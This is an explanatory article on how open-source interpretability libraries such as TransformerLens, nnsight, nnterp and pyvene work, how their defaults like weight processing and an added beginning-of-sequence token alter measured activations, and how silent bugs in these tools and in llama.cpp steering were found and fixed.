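# How open-source tools and community contributions shape interpretability methods

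## What interpretability software does and where it came from

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained AI model between its input and output text. A language model is a long series of arithmetic operations on numbers set by training. Because nobody chose those numbers by hand, even the model's developers cannot read off how it arrives at an answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer the computation and find which internal parts produce a given behaviour. Steering, a related line of work, changes a model's behaviour by editing its internal state as it runs.

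Both need software that gives access to a model's internals while it runs, and most public work relies on a few free libraries for this. The best known is TransformerLens, which the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) calls a key practical tool. Small teams maintain these libraries. Users, including students, independent researchers and hobbyists, report many of the bugs and fix some of them.

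### One prompt through a small model

Given the text "Her name was Alex Hart. When Alex", GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, correctly predicts the likely next word, "Hart". In the winter of 2022–23, the LessWrong user StefanHex built a tutorial on finding out how the model does this.

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) points out that "Hart" is a single token for GPT-2, while one recent Llama model needs four for "Colosseum". GPT-2 turns each token into a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the smallest version, and passes these vectors through twelve layers. Any vector the model computes at a layer is called an activation. The residual stream is the running vector at each token position. Every layer takes it as input, computes something and adds the result back. Information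 can move only from earlier tokens to later ones, so whatever GPT-2 needs to predict the word after the final "Alex" must reach the position of that "Alex" before the last layer finishes.

Researchers access these numbers with hooks, which are pieces of code attached to named points in the model. When the computation reaches one of these points, the hook runs and can save the activation there or replace it.

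Activation patching uses hooks to run experiments on a model. StefanHex ran GPT-2 on a version of a text with the surname "Hart" changed to "Carroll" and saved the activations. StefanHex then ran the model on the original text, using a hook to replace the residual stream at the "Hart" token, just after the seventh layer, with the vector saved from the first run. With only this change, the model's top prediction became "Carroll" and "Hart" fell to rank 1,920, so that one vector carried the surname at that depth.

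Repeating the swap at every layer and position maps where the information is stored. The surname stays at its own token through most of the layers and appears at the final token mostly around layer 10. By about layer 4, GPT-2 holds the first name, "Alex", at the position of the surname, "Hart", which lets a later layer find whatever came after "Alex" and copy it. In a simpler two-layer model, StefanHex traced this to particular attention heads, the components that move information between positions. One head marks the surname's position with the name before it, and another copies the surname to the end.

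The terminology has never quite settled. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list causal tracing, resample ablation and interchange intervention among the other names for patching, and some researchers use different names depending on the direction of the swap.

According to Lincroft and colleagues, a successful patch shows that the activation was enough to produce the other answer in that context. It doesn't show that the model needs that activation. *MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) repeated a well-known study of how GPT-2 completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Patching picked out the same three attention heads that the original study had named as the ones supplying "Mary". Yet replacing the output of all three heads with an average hardly changed the model's margin for the right name, which went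 from 3.484 to 3.520.

Whereas patching replaces one activation with another, steering adds a vector to it. This steering vector, which hobbyists mostly call a control vector, is usually the average activation over one group of texts minus the average over a contrasting group. To try to make GPT-2 continue a story more cheerfully, for example, one might subtract the average for a few dozen gloomy sentences from the average for a few dozen cheerful ones, then add the difference to the residual stream as the model writes. Bayat Makou and colleagues did this with true and false statements in a Llama 2 model, following an earlier experiment by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark. Adding the vector to the activations for false statements closed 88% of the gap between the model's ratings of false and true ones, compared with 85% in the original experiment.

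The last tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. The 768 numbers in a GPT-2 activation mean little one at a time. An SAE is a second network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each direction, or feature, stands for something a person can name. To find a feature for California, Bayat Makou and colleagues ran six sentences containing the word through a public SAE for Google's Gemma 2 model and ranked the features by their strength on that word. They then used one feature's direction as a steering vector.

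### The software under an experiment

A researcher who repeats the Alex Hart experiment writes perhaps twenty lines of code. Those lines depend on much work by other people, and different people control each part of it.

| Layer | What it does | Who decides on changes |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | Carries out the arithmetic and supplies basic hooks | Its core maintainers, under a foundation within the Linux Foundation; Meta started the project |
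| Hugging Face Transformers | Holds the code for each type of model and loads its weights | Hugging Face, a company |
| Interpretability library, such as TransformerLens or nnsight | Gives internal points consistent names; saves, patches and edits activations | A few maintainers, sometimes one |
| Model weights and SAEs | Contain the numbers that training produced | Whoever trained and published them |
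| Notebook | Holds the experiment itself | The researcher |

Interpretability researchers have little say over the lower layers. Debian's copyright record for Transformers credits the code to the Hugging Face team, with individual files from companies such as Meta and NVIDIA. In January 2026 Hugging Face published version 5, the first major release in five years. According to Transformers' *release notes* (2026), it contained 1,200 sets of changes made since the previous minor release, and some of them break older code. Software built on Transformers then has to adapt. Depscope's *transformer-lens* package listing shows 22 direct dependencies for TransformerLens, including PyTorch and Transformers.

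The middle of the stack now has layers of its own. Murano, a framework described by Bayat Makou and colleagues, accesses models through nnterp, a library built on nnsight, and uses SAE functions from another library. People who run Murano experiments may never look at any of these libraries.

Some publishers let people download a model's weights only after they accept its terms, and TransformerLens then needs an access token to load the model. In April 2024, the library's *Getting Started* page listed several models from the French company Mistral as restricted in this way.

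### How a change gets into the code

Anyone may read, copy and change open-source code, but only a few people, called maintainers, can change the official version. A user who finds a bug can open an issue, a public report on the project's page, usually on the hosting site GitHub. A user who can fix the bug can make the change in a copy of the code and open a pull request, which proposes that the project adopt it. Automatic tests run on the proposal, and a maintainer reads it, perhaps asks for revisions, and merges it into the official version. Most users get the change only with the next release, a numbered version that they can install with one command.

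In a typical case listed on TransformerLens' *Releases* page, a user named mntss submitted pull request 910, which fixed how the library handled word positions in Llama models. The maintainers released it in version 2.15.1 with one other change.

Bryce Meyer, a software engineer, took over as the primary maintainer of TransformerLens in 2024 and set out its version numbering rules in the announcement of version 2.0. *TransformerLens 2.0* explains that removing a function raises the first number, adding one raises the second, and fixing a bug raises only the third. Users can therefore tell from the version number whether their old code will still run, but not whether it will give the same results. For example, a fix to position handling can change every activation that the library computes for the affected models, yet it raises only the third number.

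The speed of this work depends on whether somebody has time to do it. When Meyer started part-time, many pull requests had been waiting a long time. In the first month, the maintainer and contributors cleared the queue, merging about 30 pull requests from around 20 people, but the issue list was still full of unanswered reports. Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source projects, counted 78 open issues that May.

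It also counted 216 forks. A fork is a separate copy of a project that its owner can change without permission. Contributors use forks to prepare pull requests, and researchers use them to freeze the code behind a paper. For example, the code for the original study of the Mary and John sentence is in a fork of *Easy Transformer*, an early version of TransformerLens. The accompanying notes describe it as a "one-time code drop" and refer newcomers to the main library. Fixes to the main library do not reach such a copy unless someone adds them.

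This process differs from academic peer review. Referees at a journal or conference read a finished paper, usually before publication, and judge whether the evidence supports the claim. They seldom run the code. A maintainer, often working alone, reads a few changed lines and judges whether they work and fit the rest of the code. Acceptance is provisional, since a maintainer can undo a merge the next day and anyone can object years later. The tests also have gaps. TransformerLens' *Contributing* guide warns that one set of end-to-end tests, for the library's older way of loading models, is currently switched off, and that changes there "land essentially untested at the acceptance level".

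Code review and peer review can both miss a function that is the wrong measurement for a paper's claim. Code reviewers may check only that the function does what its author intended, and the paper's referees may take the function for granted. The TransformerLens project page lists refereed papers that used the library, but its suggested citation for the library itself is a web address.

### From Garcon to TransformerLens

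The design of TransformerLens goes back to Garcon, a private tool at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, December 2021) describes how the company's interpretability team worked. For small models, researchers generally used a notebook and PyTorch's own hooks, but this didn't work for models too big for one machine. Garcon ran the model on a server, across as many processors as it needed, and researchers connected to it from their notebooks. They could attach a function to named points in the model to read the activation there or replace it with a changed one. One of the published examples sets a single neuron to zero.

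Garcon had only about 1,000 lines of code, built on top of Anthropic's existing systems. The team soon used it for nearly all its interpretability work, even on models small enough not to need it, because the servers kept common models loaded and researchers could get to a first plot much sooner. Elhage and colleagues did not release Garcon, whose code was closely tied to Anthropic's systems, but they offered to talk to other laboratories about building something similar.

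Neel Nanda, one of the tool's co-authors, joined Anthropic to work with Chris Olah, a founder of the field. In The Inside View's interview *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda recalled being sure about doing this work long-term only after leaving the company and getting results alone. Leaving also meant working without Garcon. In the notes to version 1.0 of TransformerLens, Nanda wrote of being "extremely frustrated by the state of open source tooling". Very little public software existed for studying models' internal workings, although there were good tools for using and training them.

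Nanda's answer was EasyTransformer, a library whose public repository dates from August 2022. It soon became TransformerLens, with changes that broke some existing code. The notes credit Garcon for the core features and describe the aim as keeping the time between having an idea for an experiment and seeing the result as short as possible. Nanda also wanted people outside the large companies to be able to take part, using a small model and a free online notebook. The podcast AXRP (2023) introduced Nanda that February as an independent researcher about to join DeepMind.

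Jonah Larson, like Meyer a software engineer by background, became the library's primary maintainer in February 2026. Two months later Larson released a redesign, which *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) describes as wrapping Hugging Face's models instead of rebuilding them, as earlier versions did. A researcher wrote the tool to suit a particular way of doing research, but engineers now decide what goes into it. Using it still takes programming skill, and Lincroft and colleagues built their own browser tool partly because TransformerLens and nnsight require users to know how PyTorch implements a language model.

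### Does the software change the findings?

Nanda created TransformerLens to make research faster, and speed may be all that shared software provides. Activation patching can be defined without mentioning any library. A patient researcher could do the Alex Hart experiment with PyTorch's own hooks and should get the same answer.

The definition of patching leaves several choices open, such as how to alter the text for the comparison run and how to score the effect. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that varying these choices could lead to different interpretability results. Library authors often make such choices for their users. Murano, for example, has a function that measures how much one component influences another. By default, it includes effects that pass through other parts of the model, and a user who wants only the direct effect has to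 change a setting. Both measurements are reasonable, but a hurried user will report whichever one the function returns. Speed may also influence research, because people tend to run experiments that are easy to run, on models that their library can load.

Shared software doesn't necessarily make findings worse. A maintainer who spends a week on a default may choose better than a hundred researchers who each spend a minute on it, and many users might notice a fault in shared code. Shared software may only speed up interpretability research, or it may also change what researchers find. That depends a good deal on whether people examine the defaults they inherit and how long a fault goes unnoticed.

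## What a library's design and defaults do to a measurement

Two researchers who extract the residual stream after GPT-2's sixth layer for the same sentence will get different numbers if one uses TransformerLens 2 and the other uses nnsight. The difference comes from how each library handles the model and from default settings that a user may never look at, not from a bug in either library.

Developers can build such a library by writing their own version of every model in one common form and copying the published weights into it, or by keeping each model's original code and wrapping an interface around it. Versions 1 and 2 of TransformerLens use rewritten models, while version 3 wraps the original code, as do nnsight, nnterp and pyvene.

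### Asking for one layer's output

In TransformerLens 2, the user loads GPT-2 with `from_pretrained`. The library downloads the weights from Hugging Face, renames and reshapes them to fit its own transformer code, and changes some of their values, a step known as weight processing. The model then runs on the library's code instead of Hugging Face's. The user runs a sentence through the model with `run_with_cache` and looks up `blocks.5.hook_resid_post`, the residual stream as it leaves the sixth layer (layers are numbered from zero). The same name works for a Llama model because the library runs Llama through the same code.

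Hugging Face's own code uses different names for the same component in different types of model. For example, the list of layers is at `model.transformer.h` in GPT-2 and at `model.model.layers` in Llama (Dumas, 2025, *nnterp*). Some layers return the residual stream on its own, while others return it with other values. Anyone who attaches PyTorch hooks by hand has to look up these names and return formats for each type of model.

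With pyvene, a library from Stanford, the user writes a short configuration instead. Its main entries are a layer, a component such as `block_output`, and a type of intervention (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024, *pyvene*). The "collect" type returns the activation unchanged, and other types replace it or add something to it. pyvene then attaches hooks to the original model, with "getters" to save activations and "setters" to overwrite them. Because the configuration is data rather than a program, the user can publish it on Hugging Face with the model, and someone else can load the same intervention. pyvene also handles recurrent networks, which run the same component at every step of a text. An ordinary hook would fire at each step, so pyvene counts the steps and intervenes only at the chosen one.

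nnsight lets the user write ordinary Python inside a marked block, as if the model had already computed its activations. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, set three neurons in Llama 3.1 8B to a value of 10 while the model read "The truth is the". The next word became "lie". The intervention took three lines, compared with six using PyTorch's own hooks.

In the design that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe, nnsight records the user's operations when Python first reaches them and runs them later. It records them as an intervention graph, which maps the operations and the values that pass between them. The model's own computation is a graph of the same kind. Getters carry activations from the model to the user's operations, and setters carry results back. At the end of the code block, nnsight joins the two graphs and runs the model, carrying out each of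 the user's operations when its inputs are ready. Reading one layer's output takes only a getter and an instruction to save the value. The combined graph can't contain a loop, so a user can't change layer 5 using the output of layer 10 from the same run.

According to NNsight's developer notes, newer versions run the user's code in a separate thread, which pauses whenever it needs a value until the model has computed it. The user therefore has to write the steps in the order the model performs them.

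nnterp is a thin layer on top of nnsight that gives the parts of each model standard names. When it loads GPT-2, it renames `h` to `layers` and `attn` to `self_attn`, for example. After that, `model.layers_output[5]` returns the residual stream after the sixth layer of GPT-2, Llama or Gemma, with any bundle already unpacked. nnterp also runs some tests on loading. They check that activations have the expected shape, that attention weights add up to one, that changing an activation changes the output, and that skipping a layer works properly. Dumas calls these sanity checks, and warns that subtle bugs could still get through.

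TransformerLens 3 does something similar with its own names. An adapter for each type of model maps the standard components to the corresponding parts of Hugging Face's code, and the library attaches its hooks there. The residual stream after the sixth layer is now `blocks.5.hook_out`, but the old name still works.

### What each design gains and loses

Reimplementing models lets a researcher write an experiment once and run it on any supported model. It also lets the library's developers decide which intermediate values to expose. For example, they can put a hook on the output of a single attention head, even if the original code never computes it separately.

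The drawback is that somebody has to rewrite every new type of model. TransformerLens 2.0 supported about two dozen model families, and Larson recalls a growing number of open requests for others. Version 3.0 supported 48 architectures and about 9,000 models at launch.

A library's rewritten version of a model can also differ from the original in small ways. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour*, a LessWrong post, introduced a version of GPT-2 without LayerNorm, one of its standard operations. A commenter shared code for loading this version into TransformerLens. The code had to reset a small constant in every layer because the library overwrote the model's value.

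Converting the weights takes time too. On the same hardware, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues loaded Llama 3.1 8B in about 21 seconds with TransformerLens and in 5 to 6 seconds with nnsight, pyvene and baukit. After loading, activation patching took about a third of a second in all four libraries, so for most experiments the slower loading only causes a short delay at the start of a session.

Wrapping a Hugging Face model avoids rewriting it, and the activations match the original's. But the library then depends on code its maintainers don't control, and one change to Transformers silently broke many interpretability experiments. Some values are also hard to reach. Faster attention implementations don't expose the attention weights, so nnterp users who want them have to switch to a slower one. Even then, nnterp finds the weights through a variable inside Hugging Face's code, and Dumas warns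 that this may stop working if Hugging Face renames the variable.

Standard names can also cause confusion. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists the name `blocks.{i}.attn.hook_out` twice, once as the residual stream after attention and once as the new name for the attention layer's output. In version 2 these were different activations, since the residual stream also contains everything that earlier layers wrote. This may only be a mistake in the documentation, but a user who relies on it could analyse the wrong vector.

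nnsight's design has another advantage, which is that the experiment doesn't have to run on the researcher's machine. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gets 25%. Much stronger open models were available, and they suggest that engineering difficulties were part of the reason. With nnsight, a user can add `remote=True` and send the experiment to NDIF, a shared service that keeps large models loaded. Anthropic's Garcon worked in a similar way, but it allowed researchers to run any code they liked, so each of them needed a separate copy of the model. NDIF accepts only a list of approved operations, which lets several users share one copy safely.

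The operations that a library makes easy can matter as much as its speed. Wu and colleagues built pyvene around interventions, and in one experiment they gave Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, sentences such as "Sarah walked because she". A probe, which is a small model trained to read some property from activations, could tell whether the name was male or female from almost every layer and position. They then trained an intervention to find where swapping the gender information would change "she" to "he", and it worked at far fewer layers and positions. A researcher whose tool offered only saved activations would probably have concluded that the model uses gender information nearly everywhere.

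### What weight processing does

The larger numerical differences come from weight processing, which TransformerLens 1 and 2 applied by default. The processing involves LayerNorm, which GPT-2 applies each time a component reads the residual stream. LayerNorm subtracts the vector's mean from each of its numbers and divides the results by their root mean square. It then multiplies each number by a learned scale, g, and adds a learned shift, c. A linear map then multiplies the resulting vector by a matrix W and adds a bias b.

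Folding moves g and c into that linear map. If n is the vector after the division, the model computes

W(diag(g) n + c) + b = W diag(g) n + (b + Wc).

The library can therefore drop g and c, and replace W and b with W′ = W diag(g) and b′ = b + Wc.

For example, a residual stream might have just three numbers, (3, 1, 2). Subtracting the mean, 2, gives (1, −1, 0), and dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.8, gives (1.2, −1.2, 0). Suppose the scale g is (2, 1, 1), the shift c is (0, 0, 1), W adds up the three numbers, and b is 0. In the original model, scaling and shifting gives (2.4, −1.2, 1), which sums to 2.2. After folding, W′ is (2, 1, 1) and b′ is 1, so the result is 2.4 − 1.2 + 0 + 1, which is also 2.2.

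Folding doesn't change the residual stream, but it does change the value between LayerNorm and the linear map. Researchers often measure how much a component raises a particular word's score by comparing the component's output with the word's direction in the residual stream. Without folding, that direction leaves out g. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026), a listing of the library's source code, warns that the results "will be misleading and may be incorrect" in that case.

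The next step, centring, does change the residual stream. The library changes the weights so that each vector a component adds to the stream has a mean of zero. The justification in the library's notes, *Further comments*, is that components read the stream only through LayerNorm, which removes the mean anyway. In the example, (3, 1, 2) becomes (1, −1, 0). LayerNorm turns both into (1.2, −1.2, 0), so everything after LayerNorm is the same.

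A researcher who saves the activation, however, sees a different vector. Its norm, or length, falls from √14 (about 3.7) to √2 (about 1.4). A probe that reads the vector's first entry gets 1 instead of 3. The effect in a real model depends on how far the mean is from zero and may be much smaller.

The library also centres the logits, the scores that the model gives to every possible next token, by subtracting their mean. Logits of 5, 3 and 1 become 2, 0 and −2. The probabilities stay the same because they depend only on the differences between logits. Centring therefore doesn't affect an experiment that measures the gap between two logits, but it changes the result of one that reports a single logit.

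The last default step in TransformerLens moves a constant, called the value bias, out of each attention head and into a bias for the whole layer. A head's output is a weighted average of vectors from the tokens it attends to, and each of those vectors includes this same constant. The weights add up to one, so the constant comes through unchanged wherever the head attends.

The original and processed models give the same output until somebody intervenes. A common test of whether a head matters is to set its output to zero. Suppose that, in one coordinate, a head contributes 4 that depends on the text and 3 from the constant. Setting the head to zero removes 7 in the original model but only 4 in the processed model, where the constant belongs to the layer. Both tests are legitimate, but they can give different estimates of the head's importance. Replacing the head's output with its average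 over many texts avoids the problem, because the constant is part of that average.

### Models that don't fit the algebra

Centring relies on LayerNorm subtracting the mean. Many newer models, including Llama and Mistral, use RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean and has no shift. It divides the vector by its root mean square and then applies the scale. Before the scale is applied, RMSNorm turns (3, 1, 2) into (1.4, 0.5, 0.9) and the centred vector, (1, −1, 0), into (1.2, −1.2, 0). Centring would therefore change the next component's input, and the model would no longer compute what it was trained to compute.

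TransformerLens skips centring for models such as Llama and prints a warning, though it still folds in the scale. The same loading command therefore returns a centred residual stream for GPT-2 and an uncentred one for Llama. A researcher who missed the warning could compare the norms of the two without realising that they are different quantities.

The library has a growing list of such exceptions. OLMo 2 applies its normalisation after a component instead of before it, so there is no following linear map to fold the scale into. Some models squash their logits into a fixed range. Adding a constant to every logit before that step changes the probabilities, so the library leaves those logits uncentred.

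Even when weight processing is algebraically exact, it can change a model's outputs slightly because computers round numbers. This matters most for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only a few components, called experts. A tiny rounding difference can change which expert the model picks, and the difference then grows. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports logit errors with a standard deviation of about 0.002 in reduced-precision tests of Mixtral. Errors of this size are harmless for most purposes, but the documentation recommends higher precision or no weight processing for such models.

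### Moving probes, steering vectors and SAEs

Researchers often train something on activations from one library and use it in another. For RMSNorm models, this should work for the residual stream, since weight processing doesn't change it. For GPT-2 and other LayerNorm models, whether it works depends on what they transfer.

Steering vectors computed from uncentred activations mostly still work in a centred model. Adding one gives the model's activations a nonzero mean, but the next LayerNorm removes it, so the output is the same as if the vector had been centred first.

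Problems arise when people rescale the steering vector to length one, as many do so that they can choose its strength separately. If the vector is (3, 1, 2), they divide it by √14, and after LayerNorm removes the mean, the part that has an effect is (1, −1, 0)/√14. If they start from the centred vector (1, −1, 0), they divide by √2 instead and get (1, −1, 0)/√2, which is about 2.6 times as large. A strength of 10 from one person's notebook may therefore have a much weaker or stronger effect in another's.

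A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a weight and adds up the results. Centring the activation subtracts its mean from every number, which changes the probe's output by that mean times the sum of the probe's weights. If the weights sum to zero, the output stays the same. Otherwise the error varies from token to token, because the mean does, and adjusting the probe's threshold won't fix it. If the probe was trained on centred activations, the researcher can subtract the mean from each new activation before applying it. Using a probe trained on uncentred activations on centred ones is harder, because they no longer contain the mean that the probe may have relied on.

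The same problem affects every feature of an SAE, because each feature starts with a weighted sum like a probe's and becomes active only if the sum passes a threshold. A shift in the input can therefore turn some features on and others off. If every activation in training had a mean of zero, the SAE also wasn't trained to handle activations with any other mean. Reconstruction scores don't transfer either. A squared error of 1 is 7% of the squared length of (3, 1, 2), but 50% of the squared length of (1, −1, 0), which is the same vector with its mean subtracted.

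Activation patching is much safer, at least for the residual stream. If both runs use the same version of the model, the same weight processing affects both the swapped vector and the one it replaces. Patching the whole residual stream in GPT-2, as StefanHex did in the Alex Hart experiment, gives the same final probabilities with or without weight processing.

### The extra token at the beginning

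TransformerLens also changes the model's input. By default, it adds a beginning-of-sequence token, which marks the start of a text. Hugging Face's software also adds this token for some models, such as Llama, but not for GPT-2. TransformerLens adds it even for models trained without one, with a few exceptions such as BLOOM.

A head's attention weights must add up to one, even when no earlier token is useful to it. In that case, many heads put most of their weight on the first token. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2025) found that this token acts as a kind of bias, with a direction that attracts attention from the other tokens. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that this pattern is useful because of how it affects the mixing of information between tokens.

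If the first token is a real word, attention heads use its position as a resting place, and the model tends to lose information about the word. By default, TransformerLens adds an extra token at the start of the input to take over that role. Its documentation says only that this default "empirically seems to give better results".

Work on SAEs provides some support for this. The LessWrong post *Massive activations* reports that running a single word after a beginning-of-sequence token gives a better representation of the word than running it alone, probably because a word at the very start has unusual activations. Another post, *The curious case of the bos token*, reports that activations at the beginning-of-sequence token differ from those elsewhere by several orders of magnitude.

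The extra token's simplest effect on an experiment is to shift every position by one. In "Her name was Alex Hart", position 4 holds "Hart" without the token and "Alex" with it. A researcher who copies a position number from code written for another library may patch the wrong word. TransformerLens' source code mentions such mistakes and recommends turning the token off when processing a fragment of a longer text.

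The beginning-of-sequence token can also distort averages, which is less obvious. Suppose one number in the activation is 3,000 at that token and about zero everywhere else. Its average is about 300 over a text of ten tokens, including the extra one, and about 250 over twelve. Someone who makes a steering vector by subtracting the average for twelve-token cheerful sentences from the average for ten-token gloomy ones will find a difference of about 50 that comes purely from length. Leaving the first position out of the average removes this error. Turning off the extra token may not, because the first real word can then take on similarly extreme values.

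### What an old notebook returns now

Larson released TransformerLens 3.0 on 17 April 2026. It wraps Hugging Face's models and no longer processes weights by default. The new default is the biggest change in behaviour, according to TransformerLens' migration guide. The results a user gets from an old notebook depend on how much of it they update.

An existing notebook that calls `HookedTransformer.from_pretrained` keeps working throughout version 3. The function still processes the weights, so the results should be the same as before. It also accepts the same arguments it did before, such as the one for loading only the first few layers.

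If the user switches to the recommended `TransformerBridge.boot_transformers`, the model keeps its original weights. The rest of the notebook can stay the same. The line `cache["blocks.0.hook_resid_pre"]` still runs because the library accepts old activation names, but for GPT-2 it now returns different numbers. To get the old numbers back, the user has to call `bridge.enable_compatibility_mode()` after loading the model. This mode folds LayerNorm's scale and shift, centres the weights and logits, and moves the value biases, as version 2 did.

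The table shows the difference for a LayerNorm model such as GPT-2, using the numbers from the examples above.

| What the notebook measures | Old loading function, or new one with compatibility mode | New loading function alone |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | (1, −1, 0) | (3, 1, 2) |
| Its norm | √2, about 1.4 | √14, about 3.7 |
| Probe on the first number | 1 | 3 |
| Output of LayerNorm | (1.2, −1.2, 0) | (2.4, −1.2, 1) |
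| Three logits | 2, 0, −2 | 5, 3, 1 |
| Gap between the first two logits | 2 | 2 |
| Probabilities of the next token | Same | Same |
| Amount removed by setting a head to zero | 4 | 7 |

A user who checks only that the model still predicts the same words will find nothing wrong. Experiments that compare a component's output with a word's direction are particularly prone to error, because without folding they ignore LayerNorm's scale. In the example with g = (2, 1, 1), they would give the first number half its correct weight.

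Much less changes for Llama and other RMSNorm models, because their residual stream was never centred and so is the same either way. TransformerLens 3 also still adds the beginning-of-sequence token, because its tokenization function works as before. A GPT-2 user who compares it with plain Hugging Face code may therefore still see different activations, even though the weights are identical, and first has to make sure that both models receive the same tokens.

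The new default seems sensible. Given the same tokens, the library's activations now match those from nnsight, nnterp and pyvene, so researchers can move SAEs and probes between them more easily. The default also suits models with reduced precision, where processing was already a bad idea. But years of tutorials and published notebooks assume the old behaviour. Larson could have made the old activation names raise an error. That would have forced people to notice the change, but it would also have broken a lot of working code.

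The version number is only a partial warning. Larson explains the jump to 3.0 by the removal of some functions and loading options, which causes visible errors. The change in weight processing can alter more results but causes no such errors.

Readers can therefore no longer tell from "we used TransformerLens" alone which activations a paper studied. They also need to know the version, the loading function, and whether compatibility mode was on. Larson plans to remove the old loading function in the next major version and may also drop the old activation names. Notebooks that still depend on what is removed will then stop with an error, and their owners will have to choose which activation values to use.

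## How faults enter, how they are found, and who repairs them

Faults come without notice, unlike the new defaults in TransformerLens 3, which Larson announced. The hardest to deal with are silent failures, in which the software returns a plausible result and no error message. Several have turned up since 2024 in the tools that people use to read and steer models.

### A missing dimension in Llama and Qwen

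Until mid-2025, a Llama layer in Hugging Face Transformers returned its output as a tuple (an ordered group of values). The residual stream came first, so researchers who attached hooks wrote `output[0]` to get it. Since version 4.54, Llama and Qwen layers have returned the residual stream by itself, as a tensor (a grid of numbers). The code `output[0]` still runs, but because the tensor's first dimension is the batch, it now returns the residual stream for only the first text.

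Suppose a researcher runs four texts, each ten tokens long, through Llama 3.1 8B, whose residual stream has 4,096 numbers for each token. The full output has the shape (4, 10, 4096). Some typical lines of code then behave as follows, where `v` is a steering vector.

| Code | Before 4.54 | Since 4.54 |
|---|---|---|
| `output[0]` | (4, 10, 4096), all four texts | (10, 4096), the first text |
| `output[0][:, -1, :]` | (4, 4096), the last token of each text | Error |
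| `output[0][:, -1]` | (4, 4096), the last token of each text | (10), the last number at each token |
| `output[0].reshape(-1, 4096).mean(0)` | Average over 40 tokens | Average over the first text's 10 tokens |
| `output[0][:] += v` | Steers all four texts | Steers the first text |

Only `output[0][:, -1, :]` raises an error, because it indexes three dimensions and `output[0]` now has only two. `output[0][:, -1]` used to give the same result, but now it runs without an error and returns ten numbers instead of four vectors. Later code will probably fail when it receives them.

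The averaging and steering lines are more dangerous because their results have the right shape. A steering vector that should be averaged over four texts is computed from only the first. With batches of 32, it would use about 3% of the data. When the researcher adds the vector, only the first of the four texts changes, so they could easily conclude that steering works a quarter of the time. Testing either line on a single prompt doesn't reveal the error, because the first text is then the whole batch.

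Hugging Face probably didn't think the new return type could break anyone's code, since the release notes for Transformers 4.54 list six breaking changes and it isn't among them. A separate section describes how the developers simplified the model files by moving out the code that handles attention weights and intermediate activations. The return type probably changed as part of that work. People who use Transformers to generate text had no reason to notice, but interpretability researchers measure these internal values.

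Dumas reports that nnterp's loading tests caught the change on the first day. The shape test requires separate dimensions for texts, tokens and the numbers in the vector. An output of (10, 4096) has no dimension for texts, so it fails. According to nnterp's *Model Validation & Testing*, the library also warns users if nobody has run its tests with their versions of nnsight and Transformers.

A test that checks only a tensor's shape can't detect wrong numbers in it. In a Hugging Face forum post, *GPT2Model model output inconsistency between different transformers versions*, a user reported that the same code for DistilGPT-2, a smaller version of GPT-2, gave different outputs after package versions changed. Someone has to compare the output values to notice such a change.

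### Steering vectors that never reached the model

llama.cpp is a program for running language models on home computers, and it can add steering vectors while a model runs. It has a separate function to build the computation for each family of models, and each function needs a step that adds the vector. The function for Command R, a model from the company Cohere, had no such step. A user could load a vector, set its strength and get the same text that the model would have written without it.

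A user's report led to a fix in llama.cpp in 2024. According to the contributor's note on the change, Qwen2 needed the same repair, and the contributor then fixed all the other models. The contributor also moved the addition into one shared function. The maintainers accepted the change with "needs testing" still in its title.

Whoever adds a new model family still has to remember to call that shared function. In 2026, a llama.cpp release added steering to Qwen 3.5, Qwen-Next and the other models that lacked it. nnsight avoids this fault because it can attach to any layer of the original model, so nobody has to write a steering step for each family.

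People who combined several vectors could run into a different problem. A hobbyist called jukofyork (2024) published vectors for fiction writing, with separate files to make a story darker or more chaotic. Each file holds directions for a range of layers. *creative-writing-control-vectors-BETA-v0.2* includes a warning that if the files end at different layers, versions of llama.cpp from before 27 June 2024 load only the first vector and show no message. Someone who loaded the dark vector and then the chaos vector would get a story that was only dark, and might think the chaos vector was weak.

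jukofyork also owned up to a slip in the files themselves. Their default strength should have been 1.0, as in the previous version, but jukofyork had left it at 0.5. Anyone who compared the two sets of vectors at their default settings was therefore comparing different strengths.

A test like nnterp's, which changes an activation and checks whether the output changes, would have exposed the Command R fault immediately. It would have missed the fault with several vectors, because the first vector still had an effect. To catch that fault, a user would have to remove each vector in turn and see whether the output changed.

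### Telling a bug from a rounding error

Developers can test an interpretability library by giving the same text to its version of a model and to the original, then comparing the logits. Meyer found in 2024 that matching Hugging Face's logits was one of the two main problems with adding models to TransformerLens, and planned to require a comparison for each new model. But even correct code rarely matches exactly, because the order of the arithmetic affects the rounding, so a difference of 0.0003 could come from harmless rounding or from a wrong formula.

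TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence* recommends repeating the comparison at higher precision. Models usually run with 16-bit or 32-bit numbers. Switching from 32-bit to 64-bit numbers increases the precision from 24 to 53 binary digits, which makes each rounding error about 2²⁹ (540 million) times smaller. If rounding caused the difference of 0.0003, it should shrink to less than a billionth. If it stays near 0.0003, there is a bug, because a wrong formula gives the same wrong answer at any precision.

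This check needs little compute or memory for a small model. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the weights alone would take up 560 gigabytes at 64 bits, and the comparison needs two versions of the model. TransformerLens advises contributors to run such jobs one after another because a single graphics card usually can't hold two models at once.

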